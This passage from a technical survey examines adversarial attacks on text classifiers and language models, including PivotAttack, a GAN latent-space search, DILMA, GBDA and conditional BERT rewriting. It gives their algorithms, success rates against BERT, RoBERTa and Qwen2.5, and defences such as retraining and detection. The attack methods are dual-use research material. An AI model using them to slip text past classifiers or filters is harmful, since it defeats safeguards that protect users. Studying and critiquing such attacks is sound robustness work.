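| Yahoo! Answers | 39.7%, 1.9% | 93.5%, 1.1% | 46.2%, 1.2% |
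| Rotten Tomatoes | 47.5%, 5.9% | 44.1%, 6.4% | 32.1%, 6.4% |
| Amazon | 15.5%, 2.2% | 21.8%, 1.7% | 6.5%, 2.0% |
| SST-2 | 30.6%, 6.4% | 52.6%, 6.1% | 29.6%, 6.4% |

The attack's 93.5 per cent success rate on Yahoo! Answers is less impressive than it looks, because Qwen2.5, given only instructions, had matched just 23.7 per cent of the questions to the correct one of ten topics before any attack. After further training, the model's accuracy was 64.0 per cent and the attack's success rate fell by half.

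PivotAttack usually beat the seven other label-only attacks in the comparison, but often by a small margin. Against BERT, it succeeded in 47.5 per cent of cases on Rotten Tomatoes, compared with 41.3 for the best competitor, but only tied for first on Yelp. Against the further-trained Qwen2.5, it led on Yelp by 0.2 percentage points. Identifying the pivots accounts for only part of its success. Against a recurrent network on Rotten Tomatoes, the full method succeeded in 50.6 per cent of cases, and in 46 per cent when Liang and colleagues chose the pivot words at random.

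PivotAttack's low perturbation rates also do not show that it finds smaller changes than TextFooler for the same text. Reviews from Rotten Tomatoes average 18 words, so a rate of 5.9 per cent is about one replaced word. With 100 queries and no scores, PivotAttack mostly succeeds on texts that a single replacement can flip, and fails on the rest. On Yelp, its rate of 1.0 per cent covers only the easiest tenth of the reviews, while TextFooler's rate of 10.6 per cent in Zhao and Xu's comparison covers 94 per cent of them, including many that may have no one-word solution.

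Searching for the words that keep a prediction from changing also risks changing the text's meaning. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", PivotAttack picks out "hard" and "resist". Liang and colleagues consider this a strength, because changing these words would destroy the positive sentiment. But a replacement that destroys the sentiment also changes the correct label, so the result is not an adversarial example.

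## The GAN attack of Zhao, Dua and Singh: searching outward from the original

The attacks described so far edit a text one word or phrase at a time. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, instead use a neural network to generate whole sentences. Their attack tests each sentence on the victim classifier and returns the one nearest to the original among those that fool it. It measures the distance between the vectors that represent the sentences rather than counting changed words.

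Zhao, Dua and Singh chose this approach because erasing or swapping words often damages the grammar. One vector represents the entire sentence, and a decoder can turn any nearby vector into a sentence. The attacker can therefore make small changes to the vector, which is not possible with individual words. However, a small change to the vector may change no words or nearly all of them.

### Turning a sentence into a vector and back

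The sentences come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers, z, into an artificial item, and the critic C gives real and artificial items a score. The training objective is

min over G, max over C: E[C(x)] − E[C(G(z))],

where x is a real item and E is an average. The critic tries to widen the gap between the two average scores, and the generator tries to close it. After training, almost any random z should produce a plausible item.

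This works well for images but not directly for text, because the generator learns from gradients and the choice of a word is not a smooth function. The attack therefore uses ARAE, a text model from *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2017). Its encoder compresses a sentence into a code, and its decoder reconstructs the sentence from that code. The generator produces codes instead of sentences, and the critic compares them with the codes of real sentences. In the attack, z has 100 numbers and the code has 300.

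A GAN only runs from z to the sentence, but the attacker starts with a sentence and needs its z. Zhao and colleagues therefore train another network, the inverter I, to minimise

E‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ · E[L(z, I(G(z)))].

The first term penalises the inverter if an item changes after being mapped to the vector space and back. The second uses a random z to generate an item, then uses L to measure how far the inverter's output for that item is from z. For text, the first term compares codes instead of words, L measures the difference between two probability distributions, and λ is 1.

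### The search

Let z′ = I(x) be the vector of the original sentence. The attack looks for

x* = G(z*), where z* minimises ‖z̃ − z′‖ subject to f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x).

The search addresses the attacker's problem from the first section, with d as the distance between two latent vectors. But it has no oracle condition, and nothing else in it checks whether the meaning has changed. Correcting a wrong prediction also counts as a success, as in BODEGA's untargeted setting.

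The simpler of two search procedures works as follows:

1. Set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw N random vectors whose distance from z′ is between r and r + Δr.
3. Decode each vector into a sentence and submit it to the victim classifier.
4. If no prediction changes, increase r by Δr and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, return the successful sentence whose vector is nearest to z′.

Like PivotAttack, the search needs only labels, but it uses far more queries. For text, N is 100 and Δr is 0.01, so reaching a distance of 0.26, the average for the most accurate classifier in the entailment experiment, would take about 2,600 queries for a sentence of at most ten words. That is more than twice TextFooler's average for a full-length film review.

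Step 5 makes little difference, because the distances from z′ to the vectors in the last draw differ by at most 0.01. The selection happens mainly through stopping the search at the first radius that yields a success. The resulting distance is only an upper bound on the smallest latent distance, since 100 random draws can easily miss a successful vector in a 100-dimensional space.

The second procedure starts with a wide range and narrows it. Suppose it first draws vectors at distances of up to 1, and the nearest one that changes the prediction is at 0.6. It then draws from the range up to 0.6 and, if none of those vectors changes the prediction, from only the outer half, 0.3 to 0.6. Once the range is narrower than Δr, it searches thin layers just inside the best distance so far, moving inward until a set number in a row have failed. Zhao and colleagues found this procedure about four times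 as fast as the first, with similar results.

### Entailment: three classifiers and 1,260 sentences

In their main text experiment, Zhao and colleagues attacked natural language inference classifiers, the type used for entailment checks. These classifiers label a hypothesis as implied by a premise, contradicted by it, or neutral. The attack changes only the hypothesis. They trained the generator on short sentences from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs.

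The weakest of the three victim classifiers averages the word vectors. The second processes the sentence with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and the third, TreeLSTM, also uses the sentence's grammatical structure. The last column gives the share of sentences for which the attack had to search farther to fool that classifier than to fool either of the others.

| Victim classifier | Test accuracy | Average latent distance | Needed the largest distance |
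|---|---|---|---|
| Word average | 62.0% | 0.12 | 15% |
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 18% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0% | 0.26 | 66% |

More accurate classifiers took larger changes to fool, and Zhao and colleagues propose using the distance to compare classifiers without labelled data. They tested only three text classifiers, but found the same relationship among 80 classifiers of handwritten digits. They give no success rate or count of changed words for the text attack. Later researchers scored it as a baseline for XVD, a paraphraser trained with the classifier's gradients.

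In one published example, the premise says that a man in blue jean shorts is grilling, and the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog" contradicts it. The attack changed the LSTM's answer to entailment with "The person is walking a dog", which is a word edit distance of 2 from the original. It fooled TreeLSTM with "A man is winning a race", which takes four edits to a six-word sentence. Both new sentences still contradict the premise if they describe the same man, so both classifiers were wrong.

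A second set of examples is less convincing. The premise is "The man walks among the large trees", and the hypothesis "The man is lost in the woods" is neutral. The attack changed the hypothesis to "The man is lost in a bed", and TreeLSTM's prediction changed to contradiction. But a man in a bed is not walking among trees, so the new prediction is correct and the sentence is not an adversarial example. For the word-average classifier, the attack returned "The man is lost at the woods". The listed prediction changes from contradiction to neutral, so the attack corrected an error.

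Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume a small enough change keeps the label, and that some of their larger changes seem to alter it. The search makes this problem worse for good classifiers. If a classifier never made a mistake, the first procedure would keep widening its radius until it reached a sentence with a different correct label, then return that sentence as a success.

A small study with human judges, using 20 sentence pairs and four responses to each question, fits this pattern. The judges rated 86 per cent of the sentences that fooled the LSTM as grammatical and 81 per cent as similar to the original. For TreeLSTM, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent. At the larger distance, fluency fell only moderately, but similarity fell sharply.

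### Translation: errors without a wrong label

Zhao and colleagues also applied the search to Google Translate's English-to-German system as of 15 October 2017. A translation has no class label to change, so they replaced the condition f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x) with a test of the output, such as whether it contained the German verb "stehen" (to stand). Starting from "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk", the search found "A man and woman stand on the bench". The system translated this correctly, and Zhao and colleagues present the result as an aid for language learners rather than a weakness.

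The other test looked for English sentences with two verbs whose translation had only one. Starting from "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating", the search found "People sitting in a living room eating", which the system translated with "Wohnzimmeressen", merging the room and the eating into one noun. The system also left out "walking" when it translated a sentence about a man "walking down a street playing". From a few such cases, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the system often dropped English verbs ending in "-ing", but they don't measure how often.

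These errors are easier to defend than the entailment results. A dropped verb is a mistake whatever the original sentence was, so the new sentence doesn't have to mean the same thing as the original. In this experiment, the search uses the original only as a starting point.

### Why the nearest vector may not give the fewest changed words

Zhao and colleagues chose latent distance, arguing that edit distance does not correspond to distance in meaning, as the negated film review in the first section also showed. But latent distance is a useful replacement only if the model places sentences with similar meanings close together, and its training may not require that.

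Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, examined this for adversarial autoencoders, a closely related type of model. These learn to reconstruct each sentence from its vector while keeping the vectors as a whole in a given distribution, usually a normal one. Neither goal involves comparing one sentence with another. Shen and colleagues prove that if the encoder can learn any mapping, the best achievable reconstruction score is the same for every one-to-one assignment of the training sentences to a fixed set of vectors. For example, if "the food is great" swapped vectors with a complaint about parking, the decoder could learn the new assignment equally well.

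They also used artificial data to demonstrate the problem. They generated five random sequences of 50 zeros and ones, then made 100 variants of each by flipping each digit with probability 0.2. The trained model reconstructed all 500 perfectly but mixed the five groups in its vector space. When they trained the model to restore sequences from damaged copies, the groups separated, because giving nearby vectors to sequences that can turn into each other now helps the model restore them. For sentences, they create the damaged copies by deleting random words.

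The same study tested ARAE on short Yelp reviews. For each sentence, Shen and colleagues found the ten nearest others by edit distance, adjusted for length, and checked how many were also among its nearest neighbours in ARAE's vector space. Fewer than 1 per cent were. They also tried to change the tense of sentences by adding or subtracting one fixed vector, so every sentence moved the same distance. With ARAE, "i enjoy hanging out in their hookah lounge" changed by one word, from "hookah" to "25th", while a sentence about an undisclosed charge became "amazing egg of the may i actually!"

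This evidence is indirect. The GAN attack uses an ARAE trained on other sentences and measures distance between the inverter's vectors rather than ARAE's codes. The theorem also assumes a fixed distribution of vectors, whereas ARAE learns its distribution. In addition, the attack's sample output is far from random. Searching around "A man playing an electric guitar on stage", it produced "A man is playing an acoustic guitar" and "A man is playing an accordion", but also "A man is playing with an elephant". The space preserves some of the subject and sentence structure, but it doesn't guarantee that few words change.

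The inverter and decoder may not reproduce the original sentence exactly, so even a sentence at latent distance 0 can differ from it. Zhao and colleagues note that the inverter must be accurate for the search to start in the right place, and they improved some results by further adjusting the vector it produced.

The two distances can lead to different choices, as an invented example shows. Suppose two rewrites of "The man is walking his dog" would change the prediction. "A person is walking with a dog" has a latent distance of 0.115 and a word edit distance of 4. "The man is walking a dog" has a latent distance of 0.135 and a word edit distance of 1. The search returns the first and stops before it reaches the second. Sorting the successful candidates by edit distance would not help, because the second is not among them. To find it, the attacker would have to continue to a larger radius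 and then compare all the successes by edit distance.

### Ren and colleagues: adversarial texts without an original

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, also decode sentences from vectors, but their main method writes text from scratch. The attacker picks a class, such as "positive", and a random vector, and the decoder turns them into a review. The review counts as adversarial if people read it as positive and the victim classifier labels it negative. Because there is no original to compare it with, its word edit distance and perturbation rate can't be computed.

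These reviews are also not lightly edited copies of training texts. In a set of one million, on average fewer than 18 per cent of a text's four-word sequences also occurred in the training data. One could still find the most similar training review, but the distance to it would not measure a change that the attack made.

The method moves the search into training. Its generator is a variational autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct texts while keeping their vectors close to a normal distribution. Ren and colleagues add two more goals to its training:

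total loss = autoencoder loss + φ · adversarial loss + discriminator loss.

The adversarial loss, weighted by φ, falls as the victim classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. Training needs the victim's gradients, so the attack is white-box, but generating texts afterwards takes no queries to the victim. The discriminator loss comes from one extra network per class, which learns to distinguish generated texts from real texts of that class.

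The texts keep their intended label in large part because of the discriminators. The table shows results for texts generated from scratch to fool a convolutional network. Ren and colleagues judged validity by hand on samples of 100 texts, counting a text as valid if a reader agreed with the intended class.

| Training | Rotten Tomatoes: success, valid | IMDB: success, valid |
|---|---|---|
| With discriminators | 90.2%, 75% | 93.9%, 73% |
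| Without discriminators | 94.1%, 15% | 94.3%, 12% |

Without discriminators, the generator can put words such as "bad" into a supposedly positive review. The classifier then labels the review negative, as a reader would. Even with discriminators, about a quarter of the sampled texts were not valid.

Ren and colleagues also tested a version that starts from an original review. The encoder turns the review into a vector, and the decoder writes a new version conditioned on the review's correct class. This fooled the classifier in 87.1 per cent of cases on Rotten Tomatoes and 92.8 per cent on IMDB, slightly more often than TextBugger, an attack that misspells words or replaces them with synonyms. The word edit distance from the original can be measured here, but Ren and colleagues don't report it. Their validity check covers only the texts written from scratch.

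In one rewritten review, "read the novel" became "love the book", among many other changes, and the classifier's prediction changed from negative with 98 per cent confidence to positive with 94 per cent confidence. After one to three hours of training, generating a text took 0.014 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger. Generation is fast because the attack writes one version of each review in a single pass and doesn't look for a successful version closer to the original.

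## DILMA: sampling from a tuned language model and keeping the smallest change

Fursov and colleagues presented DILMA (Differentiable Language Model Attack) in 2021. Unlike Ren and colleagues' generator, it draws many versions of each text from a language model. It returns the one with the smallest word edit distance from the original among those that fool a substitute classifier. An earlier form of the attack appeared in *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (2020), which dealt with sequences of items from any finite set, not only words.

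### Drawing a sentence from a masked language model

DILMA generates text with a masked language model, which, like BERT, is trained to predict hidden words. The model scores every possible token at all positions at once, and the attack samples one token for each position.

Each candidate therefore has as many tokens as the original. DILMA chooses all the words at once, and Fursov and colleagues call it a sentence-level attack, but it can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. The number of words can still change, because some words consist of several tokens. In one example, "dont stand a chance" became "do not stand a chance", presumably because the model splits "dont" in two.

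A language model can choose words that suit the sentence better than dictionary synonyms do. In the request "could you help me call a cab to the airport?", DILMA changed "call a cab" to "find a taxi", while the greedy attack PWWS changed it to "visit a cabriolet". Both rewrites have a word edit distance of 2.

An attacker could stop here and rely on chance to produce a text that fools the classifier. Fursov and colleagues call this method SamplingFool and use it as a baseline. DILMA also adjusts the language model for each input to make successful candidates more likely.

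### A gradient through a random draw

The adjustment requires a gradient, which describes how the classifier's output would change if the language model's scores changed slightly. A random draw gets in the way, because its result is either "film" or "movie" and nothing in between. The Gumbel-softmax method works around this by adding random noise gⱼ to each score sⱼ and computing

πⱼ = exp((sⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((sᵥ + gᵥ)/T),

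where T is a temperature. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, because the token with the highest noisy score is then an exact draw from the ordinary softmax probabilities.

If the noise is −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, the earlier scores of 2 for "film", 1 for "movie" and 0 for "picture" become 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so this draw gives "movie". Over many draws, "film" would still come up 67 per cent of the time. At T = 1, the formula turns this draw into a blend of 31 per cent "film", 62 per cent "movie" and 7 per cent "picture".

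DILMA uses the "straight-through" variant of this method. The classifier receives the real word "movie", but the attack computes the gradient as if the draw had produced the blend. This gradient is only approximate, but it gives a direction for changing the scores.

### The substitute classifier and the learned edit distance

The victim classifier in the experiments is RoBERTa. The attacker has no access to its gradients, so DILMA uses an LSTM as a substitute. Fursov and colleagues trained the LSTM on half of each dataset and RoBERTa on the whole dataset. The search needs no queries to the victim, but the attacker needs labelled data for the same task. In these experiments, all of that data came from the victim's training set, which an outsider would rarely have.

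The word edit distance has no useful gradient either, since it counts whole edits and treats two words as equal or different. Fursov and colleagues trained a network called Deep Levenshtein to estimate it, using about two million pairs, each containing a text and an altered version of it. The network encodes the two texts as vectors, combines these with their difference and product, and uses the result to predict the distance.

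The attack then minimises the loss

L = β(1 − DL)² − log(1 − C_y),

where DL is the estimated distance between the original and the candidate, C_y is the substitute's probability for the correct label y, and β sets the weight of the distance. The distance term is zero at exactly one edit. It also penalises an unchanged copy, which costs β, the same as a text with two edits. The classifier term falls as the substitute becomes less confident in the correct label.

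With β = 1, a one-word change that leaves C_y at 0.90 has a loss of 0 + 2.30 = 2.30. A two-word change that lowers C_y to 0.40 has a smaller loss, 1 + 0.51 = 1.51. A three-word change that lowers C_y to 0.05 has a loss of 4.05, because the penalty for edits is squared and grows quickly. With a large enough β, the one-word change would have the lowest loss.

For each input, DILMA starts from the pretrained language model and repeats these steps k times:

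1. Run the original text through the language model to get scores for every position.
2. Draw a candidate with the Gumbel-softmax method.
3. Compute the substitute's probability for the correct label, the estimated edit distance and the loss.
4. Use the gradient to update the language model.
5. Draw a set of m candidates from the updated model at a chosen temperature.

Fursov and colleagues found that updating only the final layers worked better than updating the whole model. They also tested a version without the distance term. They call this version "DILMA" and the full version "DILMA with DL".

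### The selection rule and the borderline candidates it favours

The last candidate that DILMA draws is not always the best, so the attack chooses among them with the following rule:

- If any candidates change the substitute's prediction, return the one with the lowest word edit distance from the original.
- If none do, return the one to which the substitute gives the lowest score for the correct label.

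The fallback makes sense because the two classifiers differ, so a text that fails to fool the substitute may still fool the victim. The victim can also classify a text correctly when the substitute does not. Suppose the original is "this film is a quiet delight", and both classifiers switch from "positive" to "negative" below 0.50. The scores in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Word edit distance | Substitute's score for "positive" | Victim's score for "positive" |
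|---|---|---|---|
| this film is a quiet joy | 1 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| this movie is a quiet joy | 2 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| this movie is a gentle joy | 3 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The rule excludes the one-word change because it does not fool the substitute, and returns the two-word change, which has the fewest edits of those left. The victim still labels that text positive. The three-word change would have fooled both classifiers, but the attacker cannot see the victim's scores.

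This failure is likely when a rule selects the smallest change that fools a substitute. The loss keeps falling as the substitute's score falls, even after its label has changed, but the selection rule doesn't account for how far past that point a candidate has gone. It therefore tends to pick a text that barely fools the substitute, and a small difference between the two classifiers is enough to make the attack fail on the victim. DILMA returns only one text, but an attacker could require a lower substitute score or submit several candidates to the victim.

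### Normalised accuracy drop

Fursov and colleagues compare attacks by the normalised accuracy drop (NAD) mentioned earlier. For N inputs,

NAD = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{f(xᵢ) ≠ f(x′ᵢ)} / WER(xᵢ, x′ᵢ),

where WER is the word edit distance and the numerator is 1 if the victim's label changes. The highest possible value is 1, for an attack that changes every label with a single edit.

Suppose an attack edits three reviews. It changes the first review's label with one edit and the second's with four, but makes two edits to the third without changing its label. The attack's NAD is (1 + 1/4 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.42.

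NAD combines success and distance, so an attack that changes half the labels with one edit each scores 0.5, as does one that changes all of them with two edits each. Like edit distance, it does not measure meaning, so a one-word negation can get the maximum score. Fursov and colleagues also chose DILMA's settings to maximise NAD, which gives DILMA an advantage on this measure over attacks that were not similarly tuned.

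### DILMA and the greedy attacks before retraining

The comparison includes PWWS, TextBugger, HotFlip and DeepWordBug. HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate the effect of possible replacements and a beam search to combine replacements. DeepWordBug finds important words and swaps characters in them.

The texts are short, averaging 6.6 words for AG's News items, 8.8 for requests to a dialogue system (DSTC), 8.6 for SST-2 reviews and 18.4 for Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Each cell gives NAD before and after Fursov and colleagues retrained the victim with adversarial examples.

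| Attack | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | DSTC | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.120, 0.077 | 0.071, 0.054 | 0.156, 0.034 | 0.017, 0.012 |
| HotFlip | 0.023, 0.001 | 0.034, 0.011 | 0.090, 0.084 | 0.015, 0.009 |
| PWWS | 0.156, 0.068 | 0.102, 0.072 | 0.142, 0.025 | 0.018, 0.011 |
| TextBugger | 0.066, 0.041 | 0.066, 0.059 | 0.098, 0.023 | 0.015, 0.009 |
| SamplingFool | 0.137, 0.126 | 0.040, 0.022 | 0.218, 0.113 | 0.015, 0.004 |
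| DILMA | 0.190, 0.154 | 0.045, 0.016 | 0.237, 0.111 | 0.023, 0.003 |
| DILMA with DL | 0.208, 0.172 | 0.052, 0.020 | 0.241, 0.131 | 0.022, 0.004 |

Before retraining, DILMA with DL had the highest NAD on SST-2, at 0.208, compared with 0.156 for PWWS. On Rotten Tomatoes, it scored 0.052, about half of PWWS's 0.102 and also below DeepWordBug and TextBugger. On DSTC, SamplingFool already scored well above the four older attacks, and tuning the language model added little. Tuning helped more on SST-2, where it raised NAD from 0.137 to 0.190, and the distance term added another 0.018.

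Accuracy gives a different ranking. On Rotten Tomatoes, DILMA with DL reduced RoBERTa's accuracy from 89 to 76 per cent, while PWWS reduced it only to 79. DILMA's low NAD there must therefore come from changing more words.

Dividing the accuracy drop by NAD gives a rough estimate of the number of edits per success. On SST-2, the result is 0.16/0.156, or about one edit, for PWWS and 0.41/0.208, or about two, for DILMA with DL. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points and the estimated edits per success.

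| Attack | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | DSTC | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 16 points, 1.0 | 10 points, 1.0 | 15 points, 1.1 | 2 points, 1.1 |
| SamplingFool | 22 points, 1.6 | 7 points, 1.8 | 25 points, 1.1 | 6 points, 4.0 |
| DILMA | 37 points, 1.9 | 12 points, 2.7 | 32 points, 1.4 | 13 points, 5.7 |
| DILMA with DL | 41 points, 2.0 | 13 points, 2.5 | 31 points, 1.3 | 9 points, 4.1 |

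The AG's News figures best illustrate that the smallest change in a set of candidates can still be a nearly complete rewrite if all the candidates are far from the original. DILMA caused the largest accuracy drop there, 13 points, but seems to have needed between five and six edits for texts that average fewer than seven words. Adding the distance term reduced this to about four edits, but also made the accuracy drop four points smaller.

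The estimates are probably too low. In the three-review example, the two successes took 2.5 edits on average, but dividing the drop of 2/3 by the NAD of 0.42 gives only 1.6, because 1/WER weights the shortest changes most heavily. NAD also counts changes from a wrong label to the right one, which reduce the accuracy drop. Rounding also affects the estimate when the drop is only a point or two. For TextBugger on SST-2, the estimate is 0.8 edits per success, which is impossible.

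The estimates also depend on the starting accuracy. Fursov and colleagues give RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 as 82 per cent in their description of the data, but 94 per cent in their results. The estimates use the accuracies from the results. Starting from 82, PWWS would have caused a drop of only four points, and the estimate would be a quarter of an edit per success. For AG's News, the abstract of the journal version also gives the higher of the two starting figures, 95 per cent.

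DILMA's lead over PWWS on SST-2 therefore comes from fooling the victim far more often, not from making smaller changes. PWWS was also unusually weak in this test. It reduced accuracy on SST-2 by 16 points, while in Zhao and Xu's comparison it succeeded on 85.6 per cent of SST-2 texts against BERT. Here it made an estimated one edit per success, which suggests that it rarely succeeded when it needed more than one replacement.

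### Retraining and detection

Fursov and colleagues argue that DILMA, unlike other attacks, is hard to defend against. To test this, they retrained the victim model with adversarial examples added to its training data and measured NAD again. The results support the claim on two of the four datasets. On SST-2, DILMA with DL kept 83 per cent of its NAD, while PWWS kept 44 per cent. On DSTC, DILMA with DL kept 54 per cent and still had the highest score, although HotFlip lost less.

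The claim does not hold on AG's News. The NAD of DILMA with DL fell from 0.022 to 0.004, and that of DILMA without the distance term fell from 0.023 to 0.003, the lowest score of all the attacks. PWWS fell only from 0.018 to 0.011. On Rotten Tomatoes, DILMA with DL lost more than 60 per cent of its NAD, while PWWS lost less than 30 per cent.

Retraining used 5,000 new examples, nearly as many as DSTC's 5,452 training texts but equal to only about 4 per cent of the 115,000 in AG's News. DILMA lost most of its effect on AG's News, where the new examples made up the smallest share. Repetitive output may be part of the reason. DILMA without the distance term reduced the share of distinct two-word sequences in AG's News from 0.69 to 0.63, the only such drop in the study. But the version with the distance term left that share unchanged and lost nearly as much of its effect after retraining.

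The resistance on SST-2 does not depend on tuning the language model for each input. SamplingFool, which skips this tuning, kept 92 per cent of its NAD there, more than either version of DILMA. A language model that can replace any word may produce more varied examples than a synonym list, so retraining would cover fewer of the changes the classifier will face.

Another defence leaves the victim model unchanged and filters its input. Fursov and colleagues trained an LSTM detector on 10,000 texts to separate adversarial examples from normal ones. They measured its performance by ROC AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial text a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

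| Attack | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | DSTC | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| HotFlip | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| PWWS | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| DILMA with DL | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

DILMA was much harder to detect than PWWS on DSTC, but not on SST-2, where its NAD was also highest. The detector did little better than chance on Rotten Tomatoes. DILMA's value of 0.43 on DSTC is no better than 0.5 would be, because reversing the detector's scores would give 0.57. HotFlip was the hardest to detect on three of the four datasets, which Fursov and colleagues attribute to its smaller and more careful changes. But it also did little damage, reducing accuracy on SST-2 only from 94 to 92 per cent.

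### GBDA: a table of probabilities for each input

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), which also uses Gumbel-softmax but adjusts the token probabilities directly instead of tuning a language model to produce them. For an input of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, GBDA learns a matrix Θ with n rows and V columns. A softmax turns each row into the token probabilities for one position.

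The matrix starts at zero except for the original tokens, which each get a score of 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of about 84 per cent, and a score of 15 gives it 99 per cent, so the search starts close to the original text. For a 20-token sentence, the matrix has 600,000 entries, although most successful attacks change only a few tokens. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this number of entries is excessive.

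GBDA minimises a loss with three parts:

L(Θ) = E[ℓ(π̃)] + λ_lm · NLL(π̃) + λ_sim · (1 − R_BERT(x, π̃)).

Here π̃ is a Gumbel-softmax draw from the matrix and E is the average over draws. The adversarial loss ℓ reaches zero only when a wrong label's raw score exceeds the correct label's by at least κ, which Guo and colleagues set to 3, 5 or 10. NLL is lower for text to which a language model assigns a higher probability, and R_BERT is the recall version of BERTScore, with more weight on rarer words. Unlike DILMA's loss, the overall loss here has a term for similarity in meaning but none for the number of edits.

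GBDA also gives the classifier the blend instead of a single word. If a draw is 31 per cent "film", 62 per cent "movie" and 7 per cent "picture", the classifier receives the weighted average of the three word vectors. This makes the gradient exact for the blend, but a blend that fools the classifier may no longer do so once the attack has to choose real words. Gaiński and Bałazy (2023) later developed an attack that reduces this problem by converting the probabilities to real tokens in several steps and compensating for the effect along the way.

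After 100 rounds of optimisation, GBDA draws up to 100 texts from the matrix and stops at the first one that the victim misclassifies, without looking for a smaller change among the remaining draws. Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker could also filter the drawn texts, for instance by removing unnatural ones, but they only check for misclassification. With full access to BERT, GBDA reduced the model's accuracy from 95.1 to 3.5 per cent on AG's News and from 93.0 to 1.8 per cent on IMDB.

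The attack can also optimise the matrix on one classifier and test texts sampled from it on another. Guo and colleagues optimised it on a classifier based on GPT-2 and submitted up to 1,000 texts to BERT, using only the labels BERT returned. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy after the attack, the average number of queries and the sentence similarity.

| Texts | GBDA, optimised on GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
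|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 8.8%, 107 queries, 0.69 | 10.6%, 213 queries, 0.63 | 12.6%, 357 queries, 0.57 |
| Yelp | 2.6%, 43 queries, 0.83 | 5.1%, 273 queries, 0.77 | 6.6%, 743 queries, 0.74 |
| IMDB | 8.5%, 116 queries, 0.92 | 11.4%, 454 queries, 0.86 | 13.6%, 1,134 queries, 0.86 |

If the averages include failed attacks, which use all 1,000 queries, then most of GBDA's queries went to those attacks, and a successful attack on AG's News took only about 20 queries. But the counts leave out the work on GPT-2, and the attacker needs a GPT-2 classifier for the same task. BERT-Attack's figures match those in its own paper, so they may come from a different BERT classifier.

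GBDA can discard a text that fools GPT-2 but not BERT and try another, while DILMA has to choose one text using only the substitute classifier. Guo and colleagues also found that on AG's News, a lower weight on similarity (λ_sim) produced larger changes that fooled other classifiers with fewer queries. This supports the concern about DILMA's selection rule, because it shows that a stricter limit on change can make a text less likely to fool a classifier other than the one used to find it.

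Like DILMA, GBDA can only replace tokens. Its term for preserving meaning does not always preserve the correct label. In one inference example, the premise says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official values "where available". GBDA changed the hypothesis from "There is no assigned value" for the maximum concentration to "There is varying assigned value". The classifier's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, which is defensible for the new sentence. Because the token edit distance is only 1, DILMA's rule would not have rejected this change.

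*TextGrad* (2022), another gradient-based attack, draws 20 texts and selects the successful one with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under GPT-2. If none of the 20 succeeds, the attack starts again from different initial values, up to ten times. Because it selects for fluency rather than small changes, it could choose a smooth sentence with five replaced words over an awkward one with a single replacement.

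## Conditional BERT sampling and rewrite-and-rollback

DILMA and GBDA fill all the positions of a sentence in one draw. An attack can also rewrite a sentence through a chain of small random edits, each made to the result of the one before. Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020), in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling*, used this approach because attacks that swap synonyms make only small local changes. Their attack, RewritingSampler, turned the headline "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" into "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", and the victim's label changed from world news to business. The meaning is almost the same, but the word edit distance is 4, half the headline. None of the four replacements is a synonym ("Turkey" became "EU", for instance), so TextFooler could not have made any of them.

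### Redrawing one word at a time

RewritingSampler is a form of Gibbs sampling, which redraws one variable at a time while it holds the others fixed. Here the variables are the words of the sentence. Starting from the original, the attack repeats these steps:

1. Pick a position at random and hide its word.
2. Run BERT on the rest of the sentence to get a probability for every word z in its vocabulary.
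3. Multiply each probability by a weight for similarity to the original sentence.
4. Draw a word from the result and put it in.

The weight in step 3 is

p_enforce(z) = exp(−κ · max(0, σ − sim)),

where sim is the cosine similarity between the original sentence and the sentence with z in place. Each sentence's vector is the sum of its word embeddings, leaving out very common words. A word that keeps the similarity at or above the threshold σ has a weight of 1. Below it the weight falls steeply, because Xu and colleagues set κ to 1,000.

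Suppose σ is 0.98 and BERT gives "mess" a probability of 20 per cent and "joy" 5 per cent as the last word of "this film is a quiet …". If "joy" gives a similarity of 0.985 and "mess" 0.975, "joy" gets a weight of 1 and "mess" about 0.007. The attack is then 37 times as likely to draw "joy" as "mess", although BERT alone gave "mess" four times the probability of "joy".

Every comparison is with the original sentence, so a long chain cannot drift away from it through a series of small losses. But a sum of word vectors is the same in any order, so "Turkey" and "EU" could change places, and "the dog bit the man" gets the same weight as "the man bit the dog".

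The attack always keeps the word it draws, without querying the victim first. The language model pushes the text towards a wrong label because Xu and colleagues train a separate copy of BERT for each class, on data that excludes that class. For example, the attack rewrites a sports item using a copy trained only on world, business and technology news. An attacker therefore needs labelled texts for the same task, as with DILMA.

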